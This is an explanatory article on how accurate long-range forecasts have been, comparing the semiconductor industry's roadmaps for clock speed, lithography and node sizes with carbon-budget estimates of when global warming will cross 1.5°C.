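Real processors never came near most of these numbers. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and nearly ten years later commercial processors had not doubled that speed, according to the trade site Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). The roadmap's successor, published by the engineers' association IEEE, puts the ceiling at 5 to 6 GHz (*International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary*, 2020). The 2003 forecast for 2016 was therefore too high by a factor of more than six. In Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts, a typical forecast 13 years ahead was off by a factor of less than two.

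The method had worked for short-term forecasts. The 1999 edition forecast 2.1 GHz for 2001, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching that speed. This success may have made the longer forecasts look safer than they were. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast 30 GHz by 2010. That implies growth of about 38% a year from 2002 clock speeds, slightly less than the old trend.

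The forecasters had evidence against these numbers at the time, some of it in their own tables. In the 2003 edition, the clock speed of a high-performance processor rises 18-fold between 2003 and 2018, and its transistor count rises 32-fold. Features shrink to 18% of their size, but the supply voltage falls only from 1.2 to 0.7 volts. According to the power formula, these changes multiply the power by about 35. In the same edition's power table, it only doubles, from 149 to 300 watts. Designers can close some of that gap by leaving more of the chip idle, and memory cells on a processor switch less often than logic does, but it is hard to see how they could have closed a 17-fold gap. Even 300 watts was optimistic, since processors reached their practical limit at 120 to 130 watts in the mid-2000s. The problem was also public knowledge. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor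 research, had shown a chart comparing the heat per square centimetre of a processor with that of a nuclear reactor and a rocket nozzle.

The roadmap had long given reasons why clock growth would slow, but it included the limit on power among them only in 2007, three years after processors had stopped getting much faster. That edition cut the assumed growth to about 8% a year. By 2013 the figure was 4%, a rate at which clock speed takes almost 18 years to double.

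The committee could answer that it was never forecasting. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Executive Summary* (2009) describes the roadmap as a guide to where research should focus. Its red numbers were warnings, and treating them as "on the road to sure implementation" would be "a serious mistake". This is a fair defence of figures such as 53 GHz for 2018. It works less well for 2007, because the 2003 edition raised the previous forecast for that year by more than a third, only four years ahead. The line widths in the later columns also often depended on unknown solutions, but those dates held.

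The difference probably comes from how companies responded when the known methods ran out. When one way of printing finer lines stopped working, they found another, because finer lines still made each component cheaper. When clock speeds stalled, they had an easier way to use the extra transistors, which was to put several processors on one chip and run them in parallel. This gave buyers more computing for the same power, so companies had much less reason to raise clock speeds. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) predicted that even this approach would reach a limit on the whole chip's power within a few years.

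### New machines came late or not at all

Lithography machines print finer lines with shorter wavelengths of light. After 193 nm, the industry planned to move to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nm. A venture called EUV LLC began systematic investment in 1997. The 2013 roadmap called EUV "the official hope of the industry". At an industry meeting in 2014, a speaker recalled that a presenter in 2002 had called it the next big thing, and by then the expected date had slipped repeatedly. EUV reached volume production in 2019, 22 years after EUV LLC began investing, and manufacturers took delivery of about 30 machines that year.

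The main obstacle to EUV was the light source. Early sources gave a few watts, but a factory needs hundreds to expose silicon fast enough to make money. IEEE dates the first viable source, at more than 100 watts, to 2018. According to ITRS, in 2013 EUV also still lacked light-sensitive coatings that reacted fast enough and pattern masks without defects. A factory could not use EUV until the last of these was ready.

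The nodes were delayed much less than EUV was. Manufacturers kept their 193 nm machines and exposed the same layer several times with interlaced patterns, which allowed memory to reach a half-pitch of 22 nm in about the year the 2003 edition had given. Anyone who dated the 22 nm node by when EUV would be ready would have predicted it far too late. The method required extra machines and processing, and makers of flash memory, which keeps data without power, found it too expensive. They started stacking cells on top of each other instead, with more than 100 layers by 2020.

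People made that mistake repeatedly in earlier decades. Semiconductor Engineering dates predictions of the end of optical lithography back to 1986, and cites a history by the economist Rebecca Henderson that dates them back to 1977. When SEMATECH's planners met in 1987 and 1988, their options for 350 nm features included X-rays. According to Spencer and Seidel, the industry decided as late as 1994 to extend an existing optical method to that size instead. Forecasters who expected the old technology to stop improving and those who expected the new one soon were both wrong because they underestimated how much more engineers could do with the machines they already had.

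Not every invention was late. IEEE points to three transistor changes that the roadmap called for in 1998 and that later reached production: strained silicon in 2003, a new insulator with a metal gate in 2007, and a fin-shaped channel in 2011. This is the roadmap organization's own account of its successes, and it does not give the dates the committee originally expected. These changes may have gone better because a company could introduce them one at a time on an existing production line.

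The plans for larger wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, had more to do with money, because a larger disc holds more chips and should make each one cheaper. The 1992 roadmap included 400 mm wafers from 1998. The industry chose 300 mm instead and began building up capacity in 2001. In 2003 the committee expected to need the next size, 450 mm, in 2011 or 2012. By the 2009 edition, as Allan presented it, the plan was for pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016, about three or four years later than the committee had expected in 2003.

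In April 2014, speakers at the industry meeting doubted that the move to 450 mm wafers would happen. One reason was that 80% of the cost of a wafer came from tools that process it bit by bit and so take longer on a larger one. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. If 80% of the cost grows with area and the rest stays the same, the cost per chip falls by only about 11%, before counting the cost of new factories. Wafers had kept getting larger for as long as each increase paid for itself, and the trend could not show when that would stop.

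### Node names kept shrinking when the chips did not

A node's name once gave both the half-pitch and the length of the transistor's gate, which were almost the same from the 1970s until well into the 1990s. Then processor makers began to shrink the gate faster than the half-pitch, to 60% of its previous length in each generation, to make chips faster. Some companies named their nodes by averaging the two figures, as with the "90 nm" chips of 2003, and later some used the gate length alone. Eventually, by IEEE's account, the number in each new node's name was just 70% of the previous one.

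A company that names its products this way cannot miss a node. Intel's node names kept advancing every two years, but Tech Design Forum's *Latest ITRS underlines slowdown in interconnect and IC scaling* quotes the 2013 roadmap's statement that the half-pitch of logic chips "leveled off at 40nm" from 2010 to 2013.

The committee, too, failed to predict that plateau. Its 2009 edition forecast 27 nm for logic in 2013, only four years ahead. The slower 2003 schedule had forecast 38 nm for that year and was nearly right.

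The committee handled the naming problem differently from edition to edition. By 2009 it had dropped both its "hp" labels and the term "technology node", saying that different parts of a chip now shrank at different rates and that press releases used the word without defining it. In 2013 it brought node names back to match the industry's usage. The 2020 edition of the successor roadmap restored the original definition, under which that year's "5 nm" chips belong to an 18 nm node. It also said that the commercial numbers "do not correspond to any meaningful and measurable quantity".

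Its plan for the following years shows how misleading a label can be as a measure of progress. The space a transistor takes up depends roughly on the distance between neighbouring gates times the distance between neighbouring metal lines. The fourth column below gives the density calculated from those two planned distances, and the last column gives the density if the labels were real lengths.

| Year planned in 2020 | Commercial label | Metal pitch (nm) | Density from planned dimensions (2020 = 1) | Density implied by label (2020 = 1) |
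|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5" | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | "3" | 24 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 20 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | 16 | 2.7 | 11 |

After 2028 the plan keeps the metal pitch at 16 nm, because both IEEE and ASML, which makes the EUV machines, expected lines and spaces to reach their limit at 7 to 8 nm by the end of the decade. The plan then relies on stacking transistors to increase density, with two layers by 2031 and four by 2034. If each layer counts in full, the chips of 2034 would be about 11 times as dense as those of 2020, whereas their label, "0.7", implies a factor of 51.

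## How does a carbon budget date the crossing of a temperature limit?

Climate scientists date the crossing of a temperature limit by dividing the remaining carbon budget (what the world can still emit) by yearly emissions. They can do this because warming depends on total carbon dioxide emissions and hardly at all on their timing. The chip forecasts extended a quantity through time, whereas this calculation uses time only in the final division. Wright's law also relies on a cumulative total, though the carbon version has firmer physics behind it. However, so little of the budget is left that small corrections now move the date by years.

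### Why warming follows total emissions

In 2009, three papers in *Nature* established the relationship between cumulative carbon emissions and warming. Myles Allen and colleagues found that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon, or 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, would most likely cause peak warming of about 2°C, largely regardless of when the carbon was emitted. Damon Matthews and colleagues estimated 1.0 to 2.1°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would give a 50% chance.

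In the units scientists use now, the Matthews range is 0.27 to 0.57°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) uses a range of 0.27 to 0.63°C, taken from a 2021 assessment. The estimate on which the method depends has been stable, but its range has not narrowed.

The relationship is close to a straight line because two opposing effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best. At the 2025 concentration of about 426 parts per million, an extra tonne has only about two-thirds of the effect it would have had before industrialization. But in climate models, a growing share of each emitted tonne stays in the air. Seawater loses some of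 its chemical capacity to absorb carbon dioxide as it takes up more, and warming weakens both the ocean and land sinks. The ocean took up 27% of emissions in 2016–2025 and the land 22%, according to Friedlingstein (2026), who leads the annual Global Carbon Budget. Friedlingstein reports that climate change and variability have already made the land sink 19% smaller and the ocean sink 8% smaller than they would otherwise have been.

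The timing of emissions hardly matters because two other effects, both in the deep ocean, roughly cancel. After a burst of emissions, the ocean keeps warming for decades, which raises the surface temperature, but it also keeps absorbing carbon dioxide, which lowers the surface temperature. Both processes depend on how fast surface water mixes into the depths, so they proceed at similar rates. A tonne of carbon dioxide therefore causes most of its warming within about a decade, and the temperature then stays nearly level for centuries.

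Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, so its warming depends mainly on recent emissions and does not build up as carbon dioxide's does. A carbon budget therefore counts only carbon dioxide and must allow for everything else separately.

### The formula

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published its first budget estimates in 2013. Joeri Rogelj, who has worked on them since the early 2010s, recounts on the blog RealClimate (2021) that the panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C brought the components together in a simple framework. The IPCC used the same framework in 2021:

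remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other emissions − warming after CO₂ emissions stop) / warming per tonne − correction for missing feedbacks

The warming so far is an average over the latest ten years, so scientists also subtract from the budget what the world has emitted since the middle of that decade.

A large group of researchers updates the inputs every year using the IPCC's methods. The second column below gives the values from their June 2026 edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). The uncertainties for the feedbacks and for warming after emissions stop are from Lamboll and colleagues.

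| Term | Value for 2026 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1.5°C | none, since governments chose it |
| Human-induced warming, 2016–2025 average | 1.24°C | 1.0 to 1.5°C |
| Future warming from other emissions | 0.10°C | worth about 200 billion tonnes either way |
| Warming after CO₂ emissions stop | 0°C | ±0.19°C |
| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ | 0.45°C | 0.27 to 0.63°C |
| CO₂ emitted from the middle to the end of the decade | 213 billion tonnes | comparatively small |
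| Missing feedbacks | 7 billion tonnes | ±97 billion tonnes |

Subtracting 1.24 and 0.10 from 1.5 leaves 0.16°C. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that allows about 356 billion tonnes from the middle of the decade. Subtracting the 213 billion emitted since then and 7 billion for feedbacks leaves about 136 billion. The published figure is 130 billion, presumably because it comes from unrounded inputs.

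Human-induced warming leaves out natural swings such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The observed temperature for 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* put the human-induced part at 1.36°C and attributed the difference to El Niño and an unusually warm North Atlantic.

The allowance for other emissions is partly a forecast of policy. It covers methane and nitrous oxide, which warm the planet, and sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that cool it by reflecting sunlight. Cutting sulphur dioxide therefore removes some of that cooling. Forster and colleagues use only scenarios in which the world moves to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions. In the typical scenario, methane emissions fall by about 50% between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by 20% and sulphur dioxide by 80%. If countries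 cut carbon dioxide but neglect methane and nitrous oxide, the true budget is smaller than the published one, and the possible error of 200 billion tonnes is larger than the whole remaining budget.

The best estimate for warming after emissions stop is zero because of the cancellation in the deep ocean, but the true value could be positive or negative. A negative value might do little to keep warming below the limit, since the cooling could come after temperatures had peaked. When Lamboll and colleagues counted only the positive values, the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C fell by 123 billion tonnes, which they regard as a high estimate of the effect. Subtracting that much from today's remaining budget would leave almost none of it.

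The last term covers feedbacks that most climate models leave out, such as the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. Its central value is small, but these feedbacks are hard to quantify.

### What the formula gives for 2026

The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Fossil fuels and industry produced 38.9 billion tonnes and changes in land use produced 4.1 billion, while cement reabsorbed a little under 1 billion. At that rate, the budget of 130 billion tonnes lasts 3.1 years and runs out early in 2029.

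That is the date for an even chance. Forster and colleagues also give budgets for other odds, which lead to very different dates at the same rate of emissions:

| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Budget at the start of 2026 (billion tonnes) | Years at 42 billion tonnes a year | Budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 8.1 | early 2034 |
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | around the end of 2030 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | early 2029 |
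| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | late 2027 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | autumn 2026 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | early 2026 |

The budget for an 83% chance was less than one year's emissions, and the world has already used it up.

Even this table understates the uncertainty, because its percentages reflect only the range for warming per tonne and treat every other input as exact. Using 0.63°C instead of 0.45°C in the formula, for example, gives 34 billion tonnes, close to the published budget for 83%. When Forster and colleagues include the other uncertainties, some budgets for low limits and high odds become negative. In those cases the world would pass the limit even if emissions stopped at once.

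The emissions rate, by contrast, adds very little uncertainty to the date. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The Iran conflict caused an energy shock in 2026, yet the project expects fossil emissions to fall by just 0.4%. It puts total emissions for the year at 43.3 billion tonnes. Using that figure instead of 42 billion makes the crossing about a month earlier, while an immediate 10% cut would delay it by four months. If emissions fell in a straight line, they would have to reach net zero in 6.2 years, early in 2032, to stay within the budget.

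The date the budget runs out also differs slightly from the crossing date. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-induced warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that pace, it would rise the remaining 0.13°C in 4.8 years and reach 1.5°C around 2030, about a year after the budget runs out.

The gap arises mostly because the formula deducts an allowance for warming from other emissions in advance, although some of that warming may come years later. Emitting 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds only about 0.06°C, which would bring warming to roughly 1.43°C. The allowance makes up most of the remaining 0.07°C. The budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit without eventually passing 1.5°C. Dividing it by current emissions gives a good approximation to the crossing date, but it ignores the steep emissions cuts assumed in calculating the budget.

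### How small corrections move the date

At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, a change of 0.01°C in the estimate of past warming changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or six months of emissions. A change of 0.05°C changes it by 111 billion tonnes, or 2.6 years of emissions. If past warming proved to be 0.05°C higher than estimated, the budget for the start of 2026 would fall from 130 to 19 billion tonnes and run out by the middle of that year. If it proved to be 0.05°C lower, the budget would rise to 241 billion tonnes and last until the autumn of 2031.

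Corrections of this size do happen. Lamboll and colleagues describe an update to the climate model MAGICC in which a revised historical record of particle pollution cut the 1.5°C budget by more than 100 billion tonnes.

In 2020, when the budget was 500 billion tonnes, the same correction would also have moved the date by 2.6 years. It would have changed that budget by about a fifth, whereas it changes the current one by 85%. In the random walk used for technology forecasts, the spread of crossing dates narrows as the threshold gets closer, because fewer shocks remain. An error in measuring past warming does not shrink in this way, so the forecast crossing of 1.5°C can be only a few years away and its date still uncertain by about as many years.

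The estimates for 2025 and 2026 show this on a smaller scale. In June 2025, IGCC's *Scientists find three years left of remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C* (2025), a press release from the same research group, gave 130 billion tonnes from the beginning of 2025. The world emitted 42 billion tonnes that year, which should have left about 90 billion, but the next edition again gave 130 billion. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the estimate of human-induced warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. The single-year estimate of this warming rose from 1.36°C in 2024 to 1.37°C in 2025, while the current rate would have added almost 0.03°C. This was partly because a new version of HadCRUT, one of the main global temperature records, slightly lowered the estimate of past warming.

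A year of global emissions causes about 0.02°C of warming, so a correction of 0.02°C is enough to offset a year's emissions in the budget estimate. Someone who read only the headline would have seen "three years left" two years in a row and might have concluded that the deadline was receding, even though warming had continued throughout.

Over a longer period, emissions explain most of the change. The budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between the IPCC's estimate for 2020 and the one for 2026. According to Forster and colleagues, the world emitted about 250 billion of this in those six years. Better modelling of particle pollution lowered the budget by about 100 billion more, and most of the rest came from higher estimates of recent warming. The revisions equal nearly three years of emissions, and almost all of them made the budget smaller.

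Some later revisions have offset each other. Lamboll and colleagues estimated a remaining budget of 250 billion tonnes for the start of 2023. Subtracting three years of emissions gives about 125 billion for the start of 2026, almost exactly the current estimate.

The Global Carbon Project's figures are somewhat higher. The Project estimated 170 billion tonnes for an even chance in its previous edition, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), and 150 billion, or less than four years of emissions, in November 2026. The November figure may count from a later date than the June estimate of 130 billion, so the two are not directly comparable. A difference of 20 billion tonnes corresponds to less than 0.01°C of warming, which is far too small to measure.

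Revisions to the emissions data have much less effect. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that the project raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because cement seems to reabsorb less CO2 than researchers had thought. Over the five years that the formula subtracts, the increase totals 1.5 billion tonnes, or about two weeks of emissions.

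Definitions can matter as much as measurements, as they did for chip nodes. Observed warming averaged 1.26°C over 2016–2025, against 1.24°C for human-induced warming. Using the observed figure in the formula would reduce the budget by 44 billion tonnes, about a year of emissions. The pre-industrial starting point is a larger problem, since the IPCC considers it known only to within 0.2°C, which is equivalent to more than 400 billion tonnes. Lamboll and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the effects of a given amount of further warming do not depend on the temperature in 1850. Scientists can therefore fix the starting point by convention, provided that they use the same one when they study the effects of warming. The crossing date is then comparable between studies, but it depends partly on that convention.

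### Why the limit is 1.5°C

Governments set the limit through negotiation. Small island states, which rising seas threaten most directly, campaigned for 1.5°C at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. A year later in Cancún, governments settled on 2°C and agreed to consider the lower figure in a later review. The 2015 Paris Agreement combined the two, committing countries to holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The negotiators drew on scientific advice about the damage at each level, but the IPCC didn't publish its full report on 1.5°C, which the Paris conference had requested, until 2018.

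The same formula gives budgets for limits other than 1.5°C. For an even chance of staying within the limit, the budget is 320 billion tonnes of CO2 for 1.6°C, 500 billion for 1.7°C and 1,050 billion for 2°C. Each additional tenth of a degree adds about 184 billion tonnes, or 4.4 years of current emissions.

Warming already causes harm below 1.5°C. Anderson (2026), in *Planet on Course to Permanently Breach 1.5°C Limit by 2030*, cites research showing that human-caused warming has quadrupled the likelihood of coastal floods that used to come once a century. Anderson also warns that 1.6 or 1.7°C would be enough to destroy nearly all the world's coral reefs. Some parts of the climate system may have tipping points near 1.5°C, but nobody knows exactly where they are, and negotiators did not choose the limit to match one. We can therefore infer little from a two-year error in the crossing date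 about when any particular harm will occur. The error matters more for governments and courts that have tied plans or legal duties to the limit.

A crossing need not be permanent. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit without 'overshoot'* (2026). For small amounts, the formula should work in reverse, so lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. New and restored forests currently absorb about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, by Friedlingstein's figures, and newer methods removed 0.002 billion tonnes in 2025. In some models, removing a tonne after a large overshoot undoes less warming than emitting it caused.

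## How accurate have forecasts of the 1.5°C crossing been?

Long-term warming has not yet reached 1.5°C, and most of the published dates for the crossing are still in the future. One date has passed: widely read carbon budget calculations in 2016 gave 2021, which was too early. We can compare the other dates only with the current best estimate, around 2030, which may change.

Forecasters have dated the 1.5°C crossing in two ways. One is to divide the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below the limit by yearly emissions, which gives early 2029. The other is to extend the warming trend.

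### Extending the warming trend

The trend method divides the warming left before 1.5°C by the current rate of warming. On the 2025 figures from Forster and colleagues, the remaining 0.13°C would take just under five years, which puts the crossing around 2030.

The rate of warming could be from 0.2 to 0.4°C a decade, which puts the crossing between late 2028 and 2032. Uncertainty about the present level matters much more. The likely range for human-induced warming in 2025 is 1.1 to 1.7°C. At 1.1°C, the crossing would come around 2040, while at 1.7°C it happened in about 2018. Even the measured temperature for 2025 has a margin of error of 0.13°C either way, which is as large as the warming left before 1.5°C.

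Both methods start from an estimate of past warming, so an error of 0.05°C in that estimate moves the trend date by 1.9 years and the budget date by 2.6 years, in the same direction. The trend method assumes that methane and particle pollution will go on affecting the temperature as they have lately, while the budget method assumes steep cuts in both. Agreement between the two dates is therefore some check on the arithmetic and the pollution assumptions, but it does not test the estimate of past warming.

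### A countdown that ended in 2021

Carbon Brief's *Only five years left before 1.5C carbon budget is blown* (May 2016) used the IPCC's budget of 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2011 for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C. Emissions since then had reduced the budget to 205 billion tonnes, which would last five years and two months at the 2015 rate and run out in 2021. A Carbon Brief follow-up, *Just four years left of the 1.5C carbon budget*, gave four years and one month from the end of 2016.

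By current estimates, human-induced warming in 2021 was still about a quarter of a degree below the 1.5°C limit. The countdown forecast when the budget for a 66% chance of staying within the limit would run out, not when warming would cross it. Using up that budget leaves a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit, so it should run out some time before the most likely crossing date. But 2021 was too early even for those odds, since the 2026 budget for a 67% chance lasts until late 2027, almost seven years after the countdown's date.

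The climate researcher Glen Peters showed at the time that the IPCC's carbon budget for 1.5°C did not fit the warming trend (Peters, in *Did 1.5°C suddenly get easier?*). Warming was then about 1°C and rising by at most 0.25°C a decade, so the remaining half a degree should have taken about 20 years. At 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, that meant a budget of about 800 billion tonnes, but the IPCC's figure was about 250 billion from 2015.

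In *Emission budgets and pathways consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C* (2017), Millar, Fuglestvedt and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the climate models behind the IPCC's budget. The simulations started in the 19th century and added up emissions until the simulated temperature passed the limit. When cumulative emissions in the average model reached the real-world total, the model was more than 0.3°C warmer than the best estimate of human-induced warming. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, an error of 0.3°C corresponds to about 670 billion tonnes, or 16 years of emissions.

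Millar and colleagues used the same models but started counting from 2015, and estimated how much more carbon dioxide would add another 0.6°C of warming. In two-thirds of the models, the world could emit about 730 billion tonnes without exceeding that amount of warming, or about 880 billion with ambitious cuts in other pollutants.

Peters called the implications "breath taking" but worried about what would happen if governments acted on the larger budgets and found five or ten years later that the budgets were wrong. Those budgets now look too large. At 2015 emissions, 730 billion tonnes would have lasted until 2034, which is about as far after the 2026 estimate as the countdown's end date was before it.

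Part of the reason is the starting point, which Millar and colleagues put at 0.93°C of human-induced warming in 2015. Researchers have since raised the estimate for 2017 by about 0.1°C. If the 2015 figure was low by as much, that alone would cut the remaining budget by 220 billion tonnes of CO2, or more than five years of emissions. Millar and colleagues also considered it unclear whether cleaner air would add to warming as quickly as the models simulated, and it has since added noticeably.

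The IPCC's 2018 report also used observed past warming instead of simulated warming. *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C* (Hausfather, 2021) compared the carbon budgets in the 2018 and 2021 reports after subtracting actual emissions up to the start of 2021. The remaining budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C was about 460 billion tonnes of CO2 in both reports. For a 66% chance, it was 295 billion tonnes in the 2018 report and 360 billion in the 2021 report.

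The table turns each budget into a date using emissions of about 40 billion tonnes a year for the first two rows, 43 billion (the 2019 rate) for the next two and 42 billion for the rest.

| Budget published | Runs out, 66–67% chance | Runs out, even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Carbon Brief from IPCC figures | 2021 | – |
| 2017, Millar and colleagues | 2034 | 2036 |
| 2018, IPCC | late 2027 | 2031 |
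| 2021, IPCC | 2029 | 2031 |
| 2023, Lamboll and colleagues | – | end of 2028 |
| 2025, IGCC | – | early 2028 |
| 2026, Forster and colleagues | late 2027 | early 2029 |

Forecast dates for crossing 1.5°C jumped by 13 years between 2016 and 2017, but the date for a 50% chance has moved by less than four years since 2018. The 2018 carbon budget for a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C now looks almost exactly right, partly through luck. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its range for the warming caused by each tonne of CO2, which moved the date to 2029. Later corrections for particle pollution and recent warming moved it back.

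### The trend date moved from the 2040s to about 2030

The trend method had shown that the budget was faulty, but the dates it gave at the time were much too late by today's estimates. The last column below shows the same division for figures published at different times.

| Data up to | Human-induced warming | Rate per decade | 1.5°C reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (Millar and colleagues) | 0.93°C | almost 0.2°C | about 2044 |
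| 2017 (IPCC) | 1.0°C | 0.2°C | about 2042 |
| 2024 (IGCC) | 1.36°C | 0.27°C | late 2029 |
| 2025 (Forster and colleagues) | 1.37°C | 0.27°C | 2030 |

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) stated that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Most of the width of that range came from uncertainty about how much the world had already warmed. The report put warming to date at 0.8 to 1.2°C. At 0.2°C a decade, warming would reach 1.5°C in 2052 from the low end of that estimate and in 2032 from the high end.

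The current estimate is within the IPCC's range, but at its very start. A chart in the report showed the crossing at around 2040, about ten years later than now seems likely. Hausfather points out that a less prominent forecast, in the report's supplementary tables, was closer. It drew on climate simulations of low-emission futures and put the crossing between about 2033 and 2035.

The 2021 assessment combined climate models with observations and put the crossing between 2030 and 2035, depending on emissions. Its best estimate for a moderate emissions path was 2030. According to RealClimate, some early media reports took this to mean the crossing would come ten years sooner than scientists had thought. Those reports compared the new dates with the extrapolated trend, but the model-based dates had hardly changed.

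### Most of the change came from re-measuring the past

Forster and colleagues recalculated the earlier figures with newer data and methods, so we can break down the 12-year shift between the 2018 and 2026 trend dates. They now put human-induced warming in 2017 at 1.12°C instead of 1.0°C. That correction alone moves the date from 2042 to 2036. They also recalculated the rate for 2010–2019 as 0.26°C a decade, while the IPCC had quoted 0.2°C, partly because it rounded. Correcting the rate as well moves the date to 2032. Only the remaining two years of the shift reflect warming after 2017 that was faster than the corrected trend.

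About 10 of the 12 years therefore come from revised estimates of what had already happened when the IPCC made its forecast. The split is approximate because the recalculations use data up to 2025, so the hot recent years may have influenced them.

One revision was to the temperature record. IPCC's *Back chapter figures* gives warming between 1850–1900 and 2006–2015 as 0.87°C in the 2018 report and 0.94°C in the 2021 assessment. The change reduced the warming left before 1.5°C from 0.63°C to 0.56°C, a difference of three and a half years at the 2018 rate.

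The rate was higher than the long-run average because countries were cutting sulphur dioxide pollution, whose particles had masked part of the warming from greenhouse gases. By 2025, greenhouse gases alone had warmed the world by about 1.63°C. Other human influences, mainly particles, offset 0.26°C of that, down from 0.31°C in 2017. On these central estimates, weaker cooling caused about a fifth of the warming between 2017 and 2025, and greenhouse gases caused the rest.

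Changes in emissions barely changed the forecast dates, because most of the calculations assumed that emissions would stay level, and they nearly did. The pandemic caused the largest interruption. Hausfather calculated that the budget at the start of 2021 would last 11.5 years at 2020's reduced emissions and 10.7 years at 2019 levels, so even a lasting drop of that size would have delayed the date by less than a year.

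### Has warming accelerated?

The assumed rate of warming has little effect on the 1.5°C date but a large effect on the dates of later thresholds. Starting from 1.37°C in 2025, warming would reach 2°C in 2057 at 0.2°C a decade, in about 2049 at 0.27°C and in 2041 at 0.4°C.

Observed temperatures suggest that warming has sped up. The decade 2016–2025 was 0.32°C warmer than the one before, whereas the IPCC had put the pace over 1980–2020 at 0.19°C a decade. The Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it gives off, also suggests faster warming and depends less on a few hot years. It rose from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025.

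That rise is larger than scientists expected. Forster and colleagues cite 2025 work by Myhre and colleagues that links it to greenhouse gases and falling particle pollution. They also cite a 2026 study by Ceppi and colleagues that found a decline in low cloud, which lets in more sunlight. Measurement errors could also explain some of the rise. Warming could speed up if the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than scientists had thought.

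Ten-year temperature trends are unstable, which is a reason for caution. The observed trend was 0.37°C a decade for 2010–2019 and 0.30°C for 2016–2025, so by that measure warming slowed. The first decade began with unusually cool years, and the second included the exceptionally hot 2023 and 2024. With natural swings removed, the two rates are 0.26°C and 0.27°C, practically equal given a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C.

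Forster and colleagues also find that the rate of human-induced warming has dipped slightly over the past three years, because particle pollution is no longer falling as fast. They add that smoke from the severe wildfires of 2023 and 2024 affects this part of the calculation.

The two sets of evidence concern different periods. Human-induced warming has been faster since the 2000s than before, which Forster and colleagues attribute mainly to cleaner air. A further acceleration within the past decade is much harder to establish. Anderson quotes Piers Forster as saying that recent changes are within the IPCC's projected range, but at the very top of it. Tristram Walsh, a co-author, said that unprecedented change is not necessarily unexpected.

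### How older climate models did

Climate models have a longer track record than forecasts of the crossing date. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections, ranging from one published in 1970 to one in the IPCC's 2001 report. It compared each projection with temperatures from the year it was published to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. Nobody could have tuned the models to fit those temperatures, because they had not been recorded yet.

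The first test compared the projected and observed rates of warming. The team counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Of the 17 projections, ten passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A model can fail that test because it misrepresents the climate or because its authors guessed wrongly about future emissions. Eight of the projections had assumed changes in forcing, the extra energy that pollutants trap, that were clearly too strong or too weak. The second test therefore measured how much warming went with each unit of forcing:

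implied warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

Here 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. The team calculated this ratio for each model and for the real world instead of rerunning the old models with actual emissions. Of the 17 projections, 14 matched the real-world ratio.

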